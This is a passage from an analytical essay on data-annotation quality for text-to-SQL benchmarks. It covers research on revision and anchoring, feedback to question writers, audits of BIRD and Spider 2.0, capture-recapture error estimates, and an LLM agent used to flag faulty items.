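| Ranking, Chinese–English | A | 0.526 | 0.534 | 0.549 |
| | B | 0.536 | 0.549 | 0.551 |
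| Ranking, English–German | A | 0.572 | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| | B | 0.576 | 0.613 | 0.612 |

Agreement rose in every row, whether translators revised their own work or a colleague revised it. Revision by a colleague raised it more in six of the eight rows. In one of the other two, the results were nearly equal, at 0.613 and 0.612, and in the other, self-revision was clearly better.

On both measures, a second look by the same person produced, on average, about two thirds of the gain from a colleague's revision. This fraction is rough because the eight rows overlap and the differences are small. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit of review comes from looking again, so a project without cross-review could get a good part of that benefit by having annotators reread their own work.

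When both lists had been revised, agreement was higher still, reaching 0.394 for overlap and 0.659 for ranking in the best cases. Agreement could still overstate quality if the translators shared a misunderstanding, but they could not have copied that misunderstanding from each other, because the third translator never saw A's or B's markings.

Starting from a machine's markings also helped. In every comparison but one, which was a tie, it raised agreement with the lists that people had made and revised. It took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. Both automatic systems are now several generations old.

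Riley and colleagues did not test merging two translators' independent lists, which would take the same labour as having one translator revise another's. They already had three independent lists for every translation, so they could have merged two by a simple rule and compared the result with the third. Their results support revising a list over leaving it alone, but they don't show whether revising it is better than merging it with a second independent list.

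### False markings that reviewers kept

Riley and colleagues also planted false markings in one document per language pair. They chose one or two words that none of the three translators had marked, labelled them as a major error of a random type, and mixed them with real markings. Reviewers should have deleted nearly all of the false markings.

On average, reviewers kept 12.8% of the false markings unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8% in English to German. A few reviewers account for much of these averages. The median reviewer kept 8.8% and 13.5%, respectively, while one English to German reviewer kept 78.8%.

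Most of the translators, then, caught mistakes at about the 75% rate assumed in the earlier calculations, or a higher one. But a random error label on a correct word is easy to notice, and the translators were professionals. A student checking a plausible but subtly wrong query could do much worse.

The reviewer who kept 78.8% is a particular problem for a workflow with only one immediate check. In SeSQL, such a reviewer would approve some bad items across many sessions. The organisers could check for such reviewers by planting a few wrong queries and recording who corrects them, which would also give them a detection rate.

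### How a visible answer influences the reviewer

Reviewers can approve a wrong answer because they would have made the same mistake, or because seeing it anchored them when they would have answered correctly on their own. To tell the difference, researchers have to compare reviewers with people who answer the same questions without seeing an earlier answer.

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) did this with five trained students. For each word in a sentence, the students recorded its part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between them. In "you need help", for example, "help" is a noun and the object of "need".

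The experiment used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an annotation from scratch and a second revised it. A third student revised the output of a program called Turbo, and a fourth revised the output of another, RBG. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced each annotation.

This gave the researchers three gold standards for the same sentences. They then scored both programs on each one. A word counted as correct if the program had found both the word it depends on and the relation:

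| Gold standard | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Revised from a student's annotation | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Revised from Turbo's output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Revised from RBG's output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two programs score almost the same on the gold standard that began with a student's work. On each of the others, the program that supplied the first draft scores more than three points higher. Someone choosing between the programs could reach opposite conclusions depending on which program's draft the annotators started from.

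Turbo seemed to get 17.7% of words wrong by the first standard but only 10.8% by the standard made by revising Turbo's own output, a drop of 39%. Not all of the errors that disappeared were real, since a sentence can have more than one reasonable analysis. But the fifth student, who compared the versions without knowing their origin, preferred the human-based one in 62% to 64% of its disagreements with the Turbo version and 57% to 61% of those with the RBG version.

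The students were anchored even though they had two months of training and about five months of experience on this kind of work, and even though the form required them to approve or correct every word explicitly so that they could not skip one by accident.

Berzak and colleagues did not show that revision itself does harm, because the human-based standard had also been revised. Anchoring keeps the reviewer close to the draft, and the human drafts were better than the programs'. Anchoring does harm when the draft is wrong, but in SeSQL, where most first queries are probably right, it may prevent some unnecessary changes.

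### Which errors people overlook

Beck's 2025 dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, includes a much larger experiment on correcting prefilled answers, published as *Bias in the Loop* (2025). Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value that supposedly came from an AI system, and judged whether the value was right. The researchers had actually chosen the values, including the wrong ones.

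How often people noticed an error depended greatly on its type:

| Error in the prefilled value | Share of people who noticed |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Right table, but wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Value that breaks one of the task's rules | 31% |

These rates come from only a few tables, so another set could give quite different ones. Still, the difference between the rates for slips and rule violations is large, and it fits the kinds of mistakes found in text-to-SQL data. A reviewer who compares a query with its question will probably notice a wrong year, but neither the question nor the query shows that a column mixes schools with school districts, so the reviewer has to know that from elsewhere.

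Lack of knowledge also led people to reject correct values. One table required knowledge of two ways to calculate emissions from purchased electricity. The prefilled value was right, but only 21% of people accepted it. In the review equation, *f* was 79% for that item, compared with the 1% assumed earlier. Averaging across items can hide ones like this, which most reviewers would make worse.

Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one. They made fewer corrections than the others, so they missed more errors but also spoiled fewer correct values. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for other characteristics. A SeSQL reviewer who finds fault with a query usually has to repair it, which is more work than typing a number, so some reviewers may let doubtful queries pass.

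A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. It also did not matter whether the first three prefilled values were all correct or all wrong. People who were sceptical of AI overlooked fewer errors but also rejected more correct values.

Unlike Berzak and colleagues, Beck and colleagues had no group that filled in the values from scratch. Many of the people who missed the rule violations might have made the same mistakes on their own. The low rate of 31% is therefore a reason to be cautious about review by people who don't know the rules well, but anchoring may explain only part of it.

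People who check machine-written answers face the same problem. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers for *The Consensus Trap* and report that annotators increasingly do this kind of work. In an experiment described in *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), annotators who saw a language model's labels felt more confident and tended to defer to the model, but did not work any faster.

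### Anchoring without a visible answer

Annotators who never see another person's answer can still be influenced by the items they rated earlier. In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024) had 1,640 people rate how positive customer reviews were, from 1 to 5, across 17 versions of the task. Those who began with very positive reviews gave lower scores overall, and those who began with very negative ones gave higher scores.

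After several enthusiastic reviews, a mildly positive one seems less positive by comparison. This effect is the opposite of what happens when a reviewer stays close to a visible answer. Errors were 19% larger for the first five reviews than for the last five, perhaps because people needed examples before they could use the scale consistently.

Toker and colleagues then gave people three carefully chosen practice reviews at the start. Average error was 0.47 points, compared with 0.54 after three random practice reviews and 0.58 without practice. These figures exclude the small, unavoidable error from rating in whole numbers. The researchers had developed their selection rules on food reviews, but the rules also reduced errors by 24% on hotel reviews.

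This matters less when reviewers decide whether a query is correct, because that judgment doesn't involve a scale. It could matter when they judge whether a question sounds natural or is too easy, since a merely acceptable question may seem good after a run of clumsy ones. A short practice set would be a simple precaution, whether or not the project rotates its writers.

### Reviewing a query or writing another one

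The most useful comparison for text-to-SQL would give half of the second annotators the question and the existing query, and the other half only the question. Berzak and colleagues come closest, since they also collected annotations from scratch, but they tested anchoring on drafts written by programs, not people. Little and colleagues compared people who saw earlier work with people who worked independently, but on a task where the results were hard to combine.

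In a later project on medical forms, described in his thesis, Little used both methods for different steps. Workers who named the fields on a form could see earlier suggestions, while workers who transcribed the handwriting could not. Each step ended when two people gave exactly the same answer.

About two thirds of the field names were correct and unambiguous. Two people settled on "SON" for a badly scanned box, although another worker had suggested the better label "Self". The transcriptions were extremely good as far as Little could tell, but two people working separately had apparently read a 2 in a birth year as a 7. Naming the fields and transcribing them are too different to compare fairly.

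A rough calculation shows when a fresh attempt should do better than visible review. Suppose two people each write queries for the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 10% wrong. As in the earlier example, both make the same 30 errors, which go unnoticed. Each person also makes 70 other errors. If these are independent and always lead to different results, the two people disagree on about 135 questions, which an adjudicator then reviews.

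If the adjudicator decides 95% of the disagreements correctly, about 37 of the 1,000 gold answers are still wrong, compared with 57 after one visible review in the earlier example. If the adjudicator is right only 80% of the time, the two methods leave about the same number of errors, and with a less accurate adjudicator, visible review leaves fewer.

Suppose reviewers are anchored and find only half of the unshared errors instead of 75%. Visible review then leaves 74 wrong answers, and independent work matches it if the adjudicator is right only about two thirds of the time. None of these rates comes from a text-to-SQL project, but organisers could estimate them from a small pilot.

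Independent attempts also make it possible to measure how often annotators agree. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) treats this as the main advantage of hiring two annotators and a reviewer instead of one of each, although the second annotator roughly doubles the cost of annotation. If the annotations are freely written text, they also have to be merged. For detailed image captions, *Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (2025) uses a language model to do this when annotators work independently.

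SeSQL could have kept its chain and added an independent attempt. A third annotator would see the questions in a session, but none of the queries, and write a query for the latest question. A program would then compare the two queries' results. In the film session, when the user asks about movies that cost more than ¥50, one annotator might keep the condition on length while another drops it. If their queries returned different genres, the team would know that the question should be reviewed again.

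## Feedback to writers from peers and from experts

A correction can improve later items as well as the one it fixes, because the writer may learn from it. In the example session, Mei wrote "more than 10%" for a query that uses `>=`, and Bo changed the wording to "at least". The average SeSQL student wrote about 785 questions. If one in 20 of Mei's questions describes a condition that uses `>=` and she gets it wrong every time, she writes about 39 faulty questions. Reviewers who catch 75% of these still leave about ten in the dataset. If she learns from the first correction, she makes only one or two such mistakes in half a year.

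Feedback could also change writers' habits. If a writer's follow-ups keep adding conditions, a reviewer could suggest trying something else next time, even if each follow-up is correct and needs no repair. This works only if the reviewer judges the writing well and the writer acts on the advice.

### Four ways to collect difficult questions

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a randomised trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers read a passage and wrote two multiple-choice questions about it, each with four options. The researchers wanted questions that were hard for AI models but that people could answer reliably. They assigned the workers at random to four groups:

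- The baseline group just wrote questions.
- The explanation group also had to explain the reasoning behind each answer and what made the question challenging.
- The expert-feedback group took a tutorial and then wrote questions in three practice rounds. After each round, experts graded the questions and sent feedback, and only the better writers continued.
- The peer-feedback group did the same, except that other workers did most of the grading.

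The experts were researchers in language understanding. Graders scored whether a question had one clear answer, how closely someone would need to read the passage, how creative the question was and whether the wrong options were tempting. Writers who qualified for the next round then received a message that compared their scores with the average and gave examples of their ambiguous, best-rated and worst-rated questions.

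Of the 150 people who finished the tutorial, the top 60% went on to the practice rounds, and the top 80% continued after each round. About 30 reached the final round. The cut-offs alone would have left 46, so some people presumably dropped out by choice.

Experts also graded the peer group's tutorial and first practice round, then promoted the top 20% of writers to grade the other two rounds. Five of these workers scored each question, and nobody graded their own.

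Each group produced about 1,500 questions, not counting the practice rounds. Other workers then answered the questions, and the researchers discarded the roughly 5% that had no majority answer or that most of these workers considered invalid. They collected ten answers to each of 500 questions per group. This let them identify questions that everyone answered the same way, which are unlikely to be hard merely because they are ambiguous.

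### How hard the questions were

Nangia and colleagues tested two models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA. Both are long outdated, and a current model would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, but the scores are still useful for comparing the groups because the same models answered all four sets. The table covers only the questions with unanimous agreement. The researchers estimated people's accuracy from answers they had not used to choose the gold answer.

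| | Baseline | Explanations | Peer feedback | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 340 | 307 | 277 | 271 |
| People's accuracy | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| RoBERTa's accuracy | 92.1% | 93.2% | 88.9% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa's gap to people, in points | 7.0 | 5.5 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| UnifiedQA's gap to people, in points | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

With expert feedback, the gap was about twice the baseline for both models. With peer feedback, it was somewhat larger than the baseline for RoBERTa but smaller for UnifiedQA. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the difference between two of RoBERTa's gaps is close to three points. RoBERTa's 2.7-point difference between peer feedback and the baseline could therefore easily be chance, while the 6.9-point difference between expert feedback and the baseline probably is not. The true uncertainty is larger, because questions by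 the same writer tend to be similar.

Asking for explanations did not help. About half of 100 sampled explanations were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of these were trivial, such as a remark that the question requires good knowledge.

The expert group's advantage also depends on removing the questions people disagreed about. On the whole sample with ten answers each, the gap between UnifiedQA and people was 3.0 points with expert feedback and 3.3 in the baseline, because people's accuracy had fallen from 95.9% to 92.8%. People agreed unanimously on 58% of the questions with expert feedback, compared with 71% in the baseline. Expert feedback seems to have encouraged subtle questions, some of which were too subtle. A project that can't afford many answers per question would have trouble identifying the ones that are too subtle.

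### Why peer grading did less

The workers who graded questions often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the experts. If scores are that noisy, a writer may receive praise for a weak question, and a good writer may lose their place.

But averaging several scores removes some of the noise. If alpha is roughly the reliability of a single score, the standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.71 for the average of five workers and 0.85 for the average of three experts. The averaged peer scores were therefore less reliable but still usable, so random disagreement may not be the whole explanation. The workers may also have shared a different idea of what makes a question hard, and averaging can't correct that.

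Nangia and colleagues also estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 90 models. In the peer group, difficulty rose most between the first and second practice rounds, after the only round that experts graded. A project that relied on peers from the start might therefore have gained even less.

The trial can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of selection. The writers in the final round had received three rounds of advice, but they had also outscored most of the others and earned a bonus each time they qualified. Dropping the weaker writers without giving any feedback might have worked almost as well. A test of feedback alone would need a group that received the same feedback and kept all its writers.

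### Fewer clues, more stock questions

The researchers also looked for artifacts by training RoBERTa on only part of each item. They counted generic questions by hand in a sample of 200 per group. A generic question, such as "Which of the following is true?", could follow any passage.

| | Baseline | Explanations | Peer feedback | Expert feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the question | 69.9% | 57.9% | 57.7% | 52.0% |
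| Accuracy without the passage | 41.9% | 38.3% | 43.9% | 42.8% |
| Accuracy with only the options | 34.9% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 35.7% |
| Average words per option | 3.7 | 4.1 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| Generic questions | 3% | 10% | 4% | 15% |

Without the question, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 69.9% in the baseline to 57.7% with peer feedback and 52.0% with expert feedback, which is still well above the 25% expected by chance. Peer feedback accounts for little of the drop to 57.7%, because the explanation group got almost the same result without any feedback.

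The other clues remained. RoBERTa did about equally well in all four groups when given only the answer options, and correct options tended to be longer than wrong ones in each group. The grading form had no question about option length, so writers had little reason to change it.

Expert feedback produced harder questions but also five times as many generic ones. A generic question can be difficult, since the reader may have to check every option against the passage. But the graders scored each question separately, so a writer could earn high marks by reusing the same formula. The messages may have encouraged this by showing writers which of their questions had scored best.

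The cause is uncertain, because generic questions also became more common in the explanation group, and one or two prolific writers could have written many of the 30 in the expert sample. The expert group wrote more "why" questions and fewer that began with "who" or "when", so its questions were more varied in that respect. Still, the most difficult of the four datasets also had the most generic questions, so researchers who want variety have to ask writers for it and measure it separately from difficulty.

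### A linguist who changes the task

Experts can look for writers' habits across the whole dataset instead of grading questions one by one. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had linguists do this and change the instructions while people were still writing.

Their workers did the writing task behind MNLI, which involves writing true, possible and false sentences to go with a given one. Data collection ran for five weekly rounds. One group of 37 kept the same instructions throughout. For a second group of 30, linguists studied the data after each round and adjusted the task. A third group of 32 had these adjustments and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

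Each round, the linguists banned another five to seven of the words that most strongly predicted a label. They also paid a bonus of 5 to 10 cents for sentences that met an optional challenge, such as using none of the main words in the original or referring to two different times. Workers attempted these challenges in 28.6% of items without the chatroom and 21.2% with it.

The resulting items were harder for models of the time. The table shows the accuracy of a RoBERTa model that had trained only on MNLI itself:

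| | Items from round 1 | Items from rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No linguist | 84% | 87% |
| Linguist | 82% | 82% |
| Linguist and chatroom | 86% | 84% |

The final scores are three to five points lower with a linguist. The groups already differed in the first round, before the linguists had changed anything, but the trends support the same conclusion, since the items became easier only without a linguist.

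The linguists also reduced the bias they were targeting. The association between single words and labels weakened from round to round in the groups with a linguist and strengthened in the group without one. A model that saw only the newly written sentence improved in every group as its training data grew, but it improved less in the groups with a linguist, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.049).

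Training on the linguists' data did not make models better at similar tests from other sources. Nangia and colleagues also found no clear training benefit from their harder questions. The lack of a training benefit matters less for a benchmark, whose main purpose is testing.

The chatroom made no measurable difference to the data, although it took another eight to ten hours of expert time a week. Its active users fell from 23 in the first round to 16 in the fourth. Closer contact with experts evidently adds little when the main problem is a pattern that the experts can address in the instructions.

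This approach would suit text-to-SQL, and it doesn't require rotating writers. SeSQL's organisers could have counted the transition types after each batch and paid a small bonus for the rare ones.

### Whether people learn from their peers

In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) tested whether discussing a task with a colleague improves later work. Mechanical Turk workers identified dog breeds, read licence plates or transcribed short recordings. Each worker first answered alone, then saw a partner's answer, discussed it for two minutes and gave a final answer.

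Discussion improved the answers in all three tasks. But when the same people then did two more tasks alone, they were no more accurate than workers who had not yet discussed anything.

In a second set of experiments, workers judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as protein. Discussion alone again did not improve later work, even on tasks that tested the same idea, for example that nuts are a good source of protein. Accuracy improved only on such tasks, and only when workers had also read an expert's explanation.

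The improvement seems to have come from the explanation. In a follow-up, workers who only read the explanation later made errors in 22.7% of tasks, compared with 27.3% for those who also had a discussion. The difference wasn't significant, but it provides no evidence that adding discussion helped.

Ho and Yin suggest that people often learned something too specific. A pair might work out that peanut butter has more protein than a banana, but that doesn't fully help either of them compare peanut butter with cream cheese. Likewise, Mei may accept that one question should say "at least" without thinking about the difference between "under" and "up to". As Huang and colleagues describe it, SeSQL's tool doesn't necessarily send a reason with the correction. However, Ho and Yin's workers discussed only two tasks each, while SeSQL's students could receive corrections for half a year.

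Peers can still be useful coaches. *Crowd Coach* (Chiang, Kasunic and Savage, 2018) found that coaching from other workers made people faster without lowering the quality of their work, especially in audio transcription.

### Newer trials

Several newer studies look at feedback in other kinds of work. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), Jacobsen, Mertens and colleagues compared written feedback on a mathematics lesson goal that contained three mistakes. Ten students, ten experts and GPT-4 wrote 30 messages following identical instructions. Each of 273 trainee teachers received one at random, without being told the source, and revised the goal.

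| Source of feedback | Mistakes pointed out | Suggestions followed, per message | Share of suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 1.2 | 0.5 | 42% |
| Expert | 2.2 | 1.0 | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 52% |

Peers pointed out about half as many mistakes as experts did. In a statistical model, the quality of a message predicted whether writers followed it, but its actual source did not. This suggests that writers would accept good advice from a fellow student, but that a fellow student is more likely to miss the problem. Even with expert feedback, writers followed fewer than half of the suggestions.

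A much larger trial tested automated feedback on reviews of research papers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had a system of language models comment on vague or mistaken remarks in about 19,000 reviews for an AI conference. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these reviews, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. Researchers who compared the versions blind judged the revised reviews clearer and more informative.

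Both trials measured whether people repaired the text in front of them, so they provide little evidence about later work. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) provides more relevant evidence from a randomised trial of 1,030 tutors, some of whom received automated feedback on their own teaching after each session. These tutors made more use of techniques that get learners to talk, and their learners reasoned aloud more, but the balance of talk between tutor and learner did not change. Feedback can evidently change some aspects of later work without the removal of weaker workers.

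Practice alone may not be enough to improve annotators' work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared annotators' work before and after a project on recognising attempts to influence others. The average number of possible consequences listed by experts rose from 2.3 to 3.3, while the average for non-experts stayed at about 2.5. These counts don't show whether the additional answers were right.

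*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) is the newer study closest to benchmark writing, but it was not randomised. It followed two groups of annotators who wrote conversations for testing AI systems that answer from documents. Seven annotators worked for the same company as the researchers and could ask them questions at any time. The other 40 worked for an outside firm, and all their questions and feedback went through an intermediary.

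In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations of about four turns, and most were too easy. After feedback, the internal group averaged 7.6 turns and had to correct the AI system's answer in 7.0 of them, a sign that the questions were challenging. The outside group averaged 4.2 turns and corrected 3.0. Some of this difference comes from length, but the internal group also corrected a larger share of turns, about 92% compared with 71%.

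Because the groups were similar in the pilot, direct contact may have helped. But the company paid its own annotators by the hour and the outside annotators per accepted conversation, which rewarded the outside group for finishing quickly. The internal annotators also reviewed both groups' work, and accepted 87% of their own group's conversations and 69% of the outside group's. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest having the outside group write and the internal group review, since the outside group can produce far more.

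### What this means for SeSQL

The weak result for peers in Nangia and colleagues' trial doesn't show that SeSQL's peer review failed. The workers in the trial only gave scores, which the researchers used for feedback and selection, whereas SeSQL's students had trained for the task and corrected their peers' questions. The students also judged something more definite. Two people may reasonably disagree about whether a question is creative, but a question that says "more than" does not match a query that uses `>=`.

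SeSQL's peer review is better suited to teaching writers about clear mistakes than to making their questions more varied, since each student sees only one submission at a time. The senior annotators could more easily notice habits, and the students may have learned as much from their meetings about common mistakes as from individual corrections. The students also had a reason to pay attention, because their pay depended partly on quality.

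Researchers could test whether returning corrections helps, with little extra work. The annotation tool would send corrections back to a random half of the students. For the other half, a senior annotator would approve the corrections without telling the writers. If the first half then made fewer mistakes than the second of the kinds that colleagues had already corrected, the feedback would be working. Researchers could also add a one-line reason to some of the corrections to see whether students apply those more widely.

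## What audits find in benchmarks that had been reviewed

Auditors recheck a published benchmark for mistakes that the original reviewers missed. Jin and colleagues audited two text-to-SQL benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0, which had both received more checking than most datasets do.

Two annotators independently wrote each query in BIRD, and experts settled the differences. Many items also come with a hint, such as a definition or a formula. Li and colleagues had experts check that each query ran, returned a result and followed from the question and any hint. In September 2023, the team announced on its website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, that it had rechecked the whole development set and fixed every error it found. The fixes raised GPT-4's accuracy from 46.4% to 49.2%. In June 2024, the team released 500 items as a set called Mini-Dev and described them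 as "high-quality".

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Spider 2.0*, collected much longer queries for business databases. Eight of the paper's authors rewrote real queries from tutorials and forums and wrote the questions afterwards, as in SeSQL. At least three annotators reviewed every item. The first validators found errors in 45% of the items. After corrections, a second group found errors in 5%, which the team also corrected.

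Jin and colleagues searched both benchmarks for errors in three steps. First, an AI agent examined every item and reported any problem it suspected. Two of the researchers then judged each flagged item independently, and all four discussed any disagreements. Finally, they looked for the same kinds of error in other items on the same databases. For BIRD, they also included 161 faulty items that a team at the company Arcwise had found in 2024.

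| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Items audited | 498 | 121 |
| Items the agent flagged | 274 | 79 |
| Flagged items the researchers confirmed | 228 | 70 |
| All items with errors | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

Spider 2.0-Snow, the version of Spider 2.0 that runs entirely on the Snowflake database system, has 547 items, but only 121 had a public gold query. If those 121 were a random sample, the error rate across the full benchmark would probably lie between 54% and 71%. They weren't chosen at random, though, so the error rate among the remaining items could be higher or lower.

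### Why a falling number of corrections can mislead

Jin and colleagues found errors in 62.8% of Spider 2.0's items, even though the share found wrong during validation had fallen from 45% in the first round to 5% in the second. If each round found the same share of the remaining errors, that share must be about 89%, because the second round found a ninth as many as the first. About 51% of the items would then have been wrong at the start, and only 0.6% would still be wrong after two rounds.

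The calculation fails because it leaves out shared errors, which the validators could not recognise. The second group of validators came from the same small team as the first, so they probably had similar knowledge and missed the same errors.

The two teams may also have defined errors differently. If a validator thinks a question is clear enough but an outside auditor sees a second reading, only the auditor will record a problem. But some of the errors in Spider 2.0 are plain mistakes. One question asks about the weather within 5 kilometres of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The gold query reverses the coordinates, so it looks for weather in north-western Ukraine. Running the query wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, because the results would still look like ordinary weather data.

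### One misconception, several items

The errors fall into the four groups described at the start. An item can belong to more than one.

| Error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | 77 | 37 |
| The query does not fit the data | 152 | 44 |
| The annotator has a fact wrong | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 |

In both benchmarks, the most common problem is a query that doesn't fit the data, and a reviewer has to know the database well to catch it.

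Many of the errors also recur. The examples that Jin and colleagues list for BIRD include six misconceptions that together affect 31 items:

| Misconception | Items affected |
|---|---|
| "K-12" means grades 1 to 12 | 3 |
| The column that separates schools from school districts is of no use | 5 |
| Whoever edited an online post is its owner | 6 |
| Each event has only one row in the budget table | 3 |
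| A racing driver listed as "+1 Lap" did not finish the race | 5 |
| A patient's age is the current year minus the year of birth | 9 |

A Formula 1 fan would notice the racing mistake, since "+1 Lap" means the driver finished one lap behind the winner. A reviewer who doesn't follow the sport could approve all five items. Two independent annotators evidently did not keep such mistakes out of BIRD, and the experts who made the final choice may even have introduced some.

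The Spider 2.0 errors also recur. Four queries are meant to include everything through an end date, but they stop at midnight at the start of that day and omit its data. In seven items, the gold query removes quotation marks from the text it returns, but the question doesn't mention this, so a system that keeps them gets no credit. In these seven, the annotators began with a complicated query and left one of its details out of the question. SeSQL's rule that a second person writes the question makes this less likely, but only if that person notices every detail of the query.

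### How much depends on ambiguity

Arcwise found faults in 161 Mini-Dev items, or 32% of the set. Jin and colleagues found faults in 53% of the same set, perhaps only because they were stricter about ambiguous wording.

Their counts show that this can't explain the whole difference. They marked 78 items as ambiguous. If none of these had any other fault, 185 items would remain, or 37% of the set, which is still more than Arcwise found with every kind of error included. The true figure without ambiguity is higher if some of the 78 have other faults, but it can't be above 52%, because the other three groups contain only 257 entries in total. In Spider 2.0-Snow, at least 48% of the items have a fault other than ambiguity.

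A separate sample gave similar results. Jin and colleagues checked 100 random items from BIRD's full development set and changed 48, including the gold query in 41. They may have changed some of those queries only to match a clarified question, so somewhat fewer than 41 may have been wrong originally.

Every factual error should not necessarily count against a benchmark, either. The K-12 item includes a hint that defines K-12 as grades 1 through 12. A system that follows the hint produces the gold answer and gets full marks, which is reasonable if the purpose is to test whether it can follow a definition. But the definition is wrong because it omits kindergarten, and a system that corrects it loses a point.

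An older result is hard to reconcile with an error rate of around a half. Li and colleagues had data engineers and database students answer BIRD's hidden test questions. With the hints, the participants' results matched the gold results 93% of the time. If 40% of the gold results were wrong and the participants answered correctly, they could have matched at most 60%. The test set may be cleaner than the development set, many faulty queries may happen to return the right rows, or people with similar training may have made the same assumptions as the annotators. All three could be partly true, and outsiders can't easily check because the test set is secret.

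The reported rates also depend on when and how someone counts, so a difference of a few points between two audits means little. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken*, an earlier version of Jin and colleagues' audit, reports 80 faulty items in Spider 2.0-Snow, while the later version reports 76. The earlier count used the questions from before the Spider 2.0 team clarified some of them in July 2025, which may explain the difference. The earlier version also gives the rate from Arcwise's audit as 32% in one place and 36% in another.

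### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Comparing two searches of the same data gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included about half of all the fish.

For BIRD Mini-Dev, the first catch is Arcwise's 161 faulty items, and the second is the 228 that the agent flagged and the researchers confirmed. Both lists contain 138 of the same items. The agent therefore found 138 of Arcwise's 161, or 85.7%. If it also found 85.7% of all the faulty items, their total number is 228 / 0.857, or 266. In general:

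estimated total = (found by the first search × found by the second search) / found by both

Here the estimate is (161 × 228) / 138 = 266. The two lists contain 251 different items, which leaves about 15 that neither search found. Jin and colleagues then found 12 more by looking for recurring errors, bringing the total to 263 of the estimated 266.

However, the formula assumes that the two searches are independent, so that an item Arcwise found was no easier for the agent to find than any other. That is unlikely, because some errors, such as a missing condition, are easy for anyone to spot, while others, such as a misunderstanding about how a hospital records diagnoses, are hard for nearly everyone. When both searches find mainly the easy errors, their lists overlap more than those of independent searches would, and the estimate is too low.

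Suppose there are 305 faulty items, 240 easy to find and 65 hard. The agent finds 215 of the easy ones and 13 of the hard ones, and Arcwise finds 152 and 9. If the searches are independent within each group, both find about 136 of the same easy items and two of the same hard ones. The totals then match the real data, with 228 found by the agent, 161 by Arcwise and 138 by both, so the estimate is still 266, which is 39 too low. Errors that neither search could recognise don't affect the formula, so there could be any number of them.

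Two other problems affect the estimate. First, some items are on both lists for different reasons. Jin and colleagues name nine that earlier auditors had marked for one error and that turned out to contain another, so the formula estimates the number of faulty items rather than the number of errors. Second, if some of the 23 items that only Arcwise listed are matters of opinion, the agent missed fewer true errors than it seems and the estimate is too high. I would guess this matters less than the overlap of easy errors, but nobody has measured either effect.

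### An AI agent as reviewer

Jin and colleagues' agent, SAR-Agent, runs on OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025. It takes a question, its hint and the gold query, then writes a small test query, looks at the result and decides what to test next, for up to 30 rounds. For the channel session, it might list the channels with a share of exactly 10% to see whether `>` and `>=` give different results. At the end, it writes a report that gives its reasons and often proposes a corrected query.

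The researchers confirmed 83% of the items it flagged in BIRD and 89% in Spider 2.0 (its precision). It missed the 23 items that only Arcwise had found and the 12 found in the search for recurring errors, so it caught at most 87% of BIRD's faulty items. In Spider 2.0, it missed at least six of 76.

The agent's 83% precision was high mainly because half the items were wrong, and it would be lower on cleaner data. The agent raised up to 46 false alarms among the 235 BIRD Mini-Dev items with no known error, or about 20%. The share was also about 20% in Spider 2.0. In a benchmark of 1,000 items with an error rate of 5%, an equally good agent would find about 43 of the 50 errors and raise about 186 false alarms, so fewer than one in five of its reports would be right.

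If a project accepted every report automatically, review could spoil up to 20% of correct items (*f* in the review equation). In the workflow Jin and colleagues propose, the annotator instead reads the report and either revises the item or disputes the report, and an expert decides disputes. SeSQL handled corrections in much the same way, except that another student wrote them. An agent can report on an item within minutes, before anyone has built a follow-up on it.

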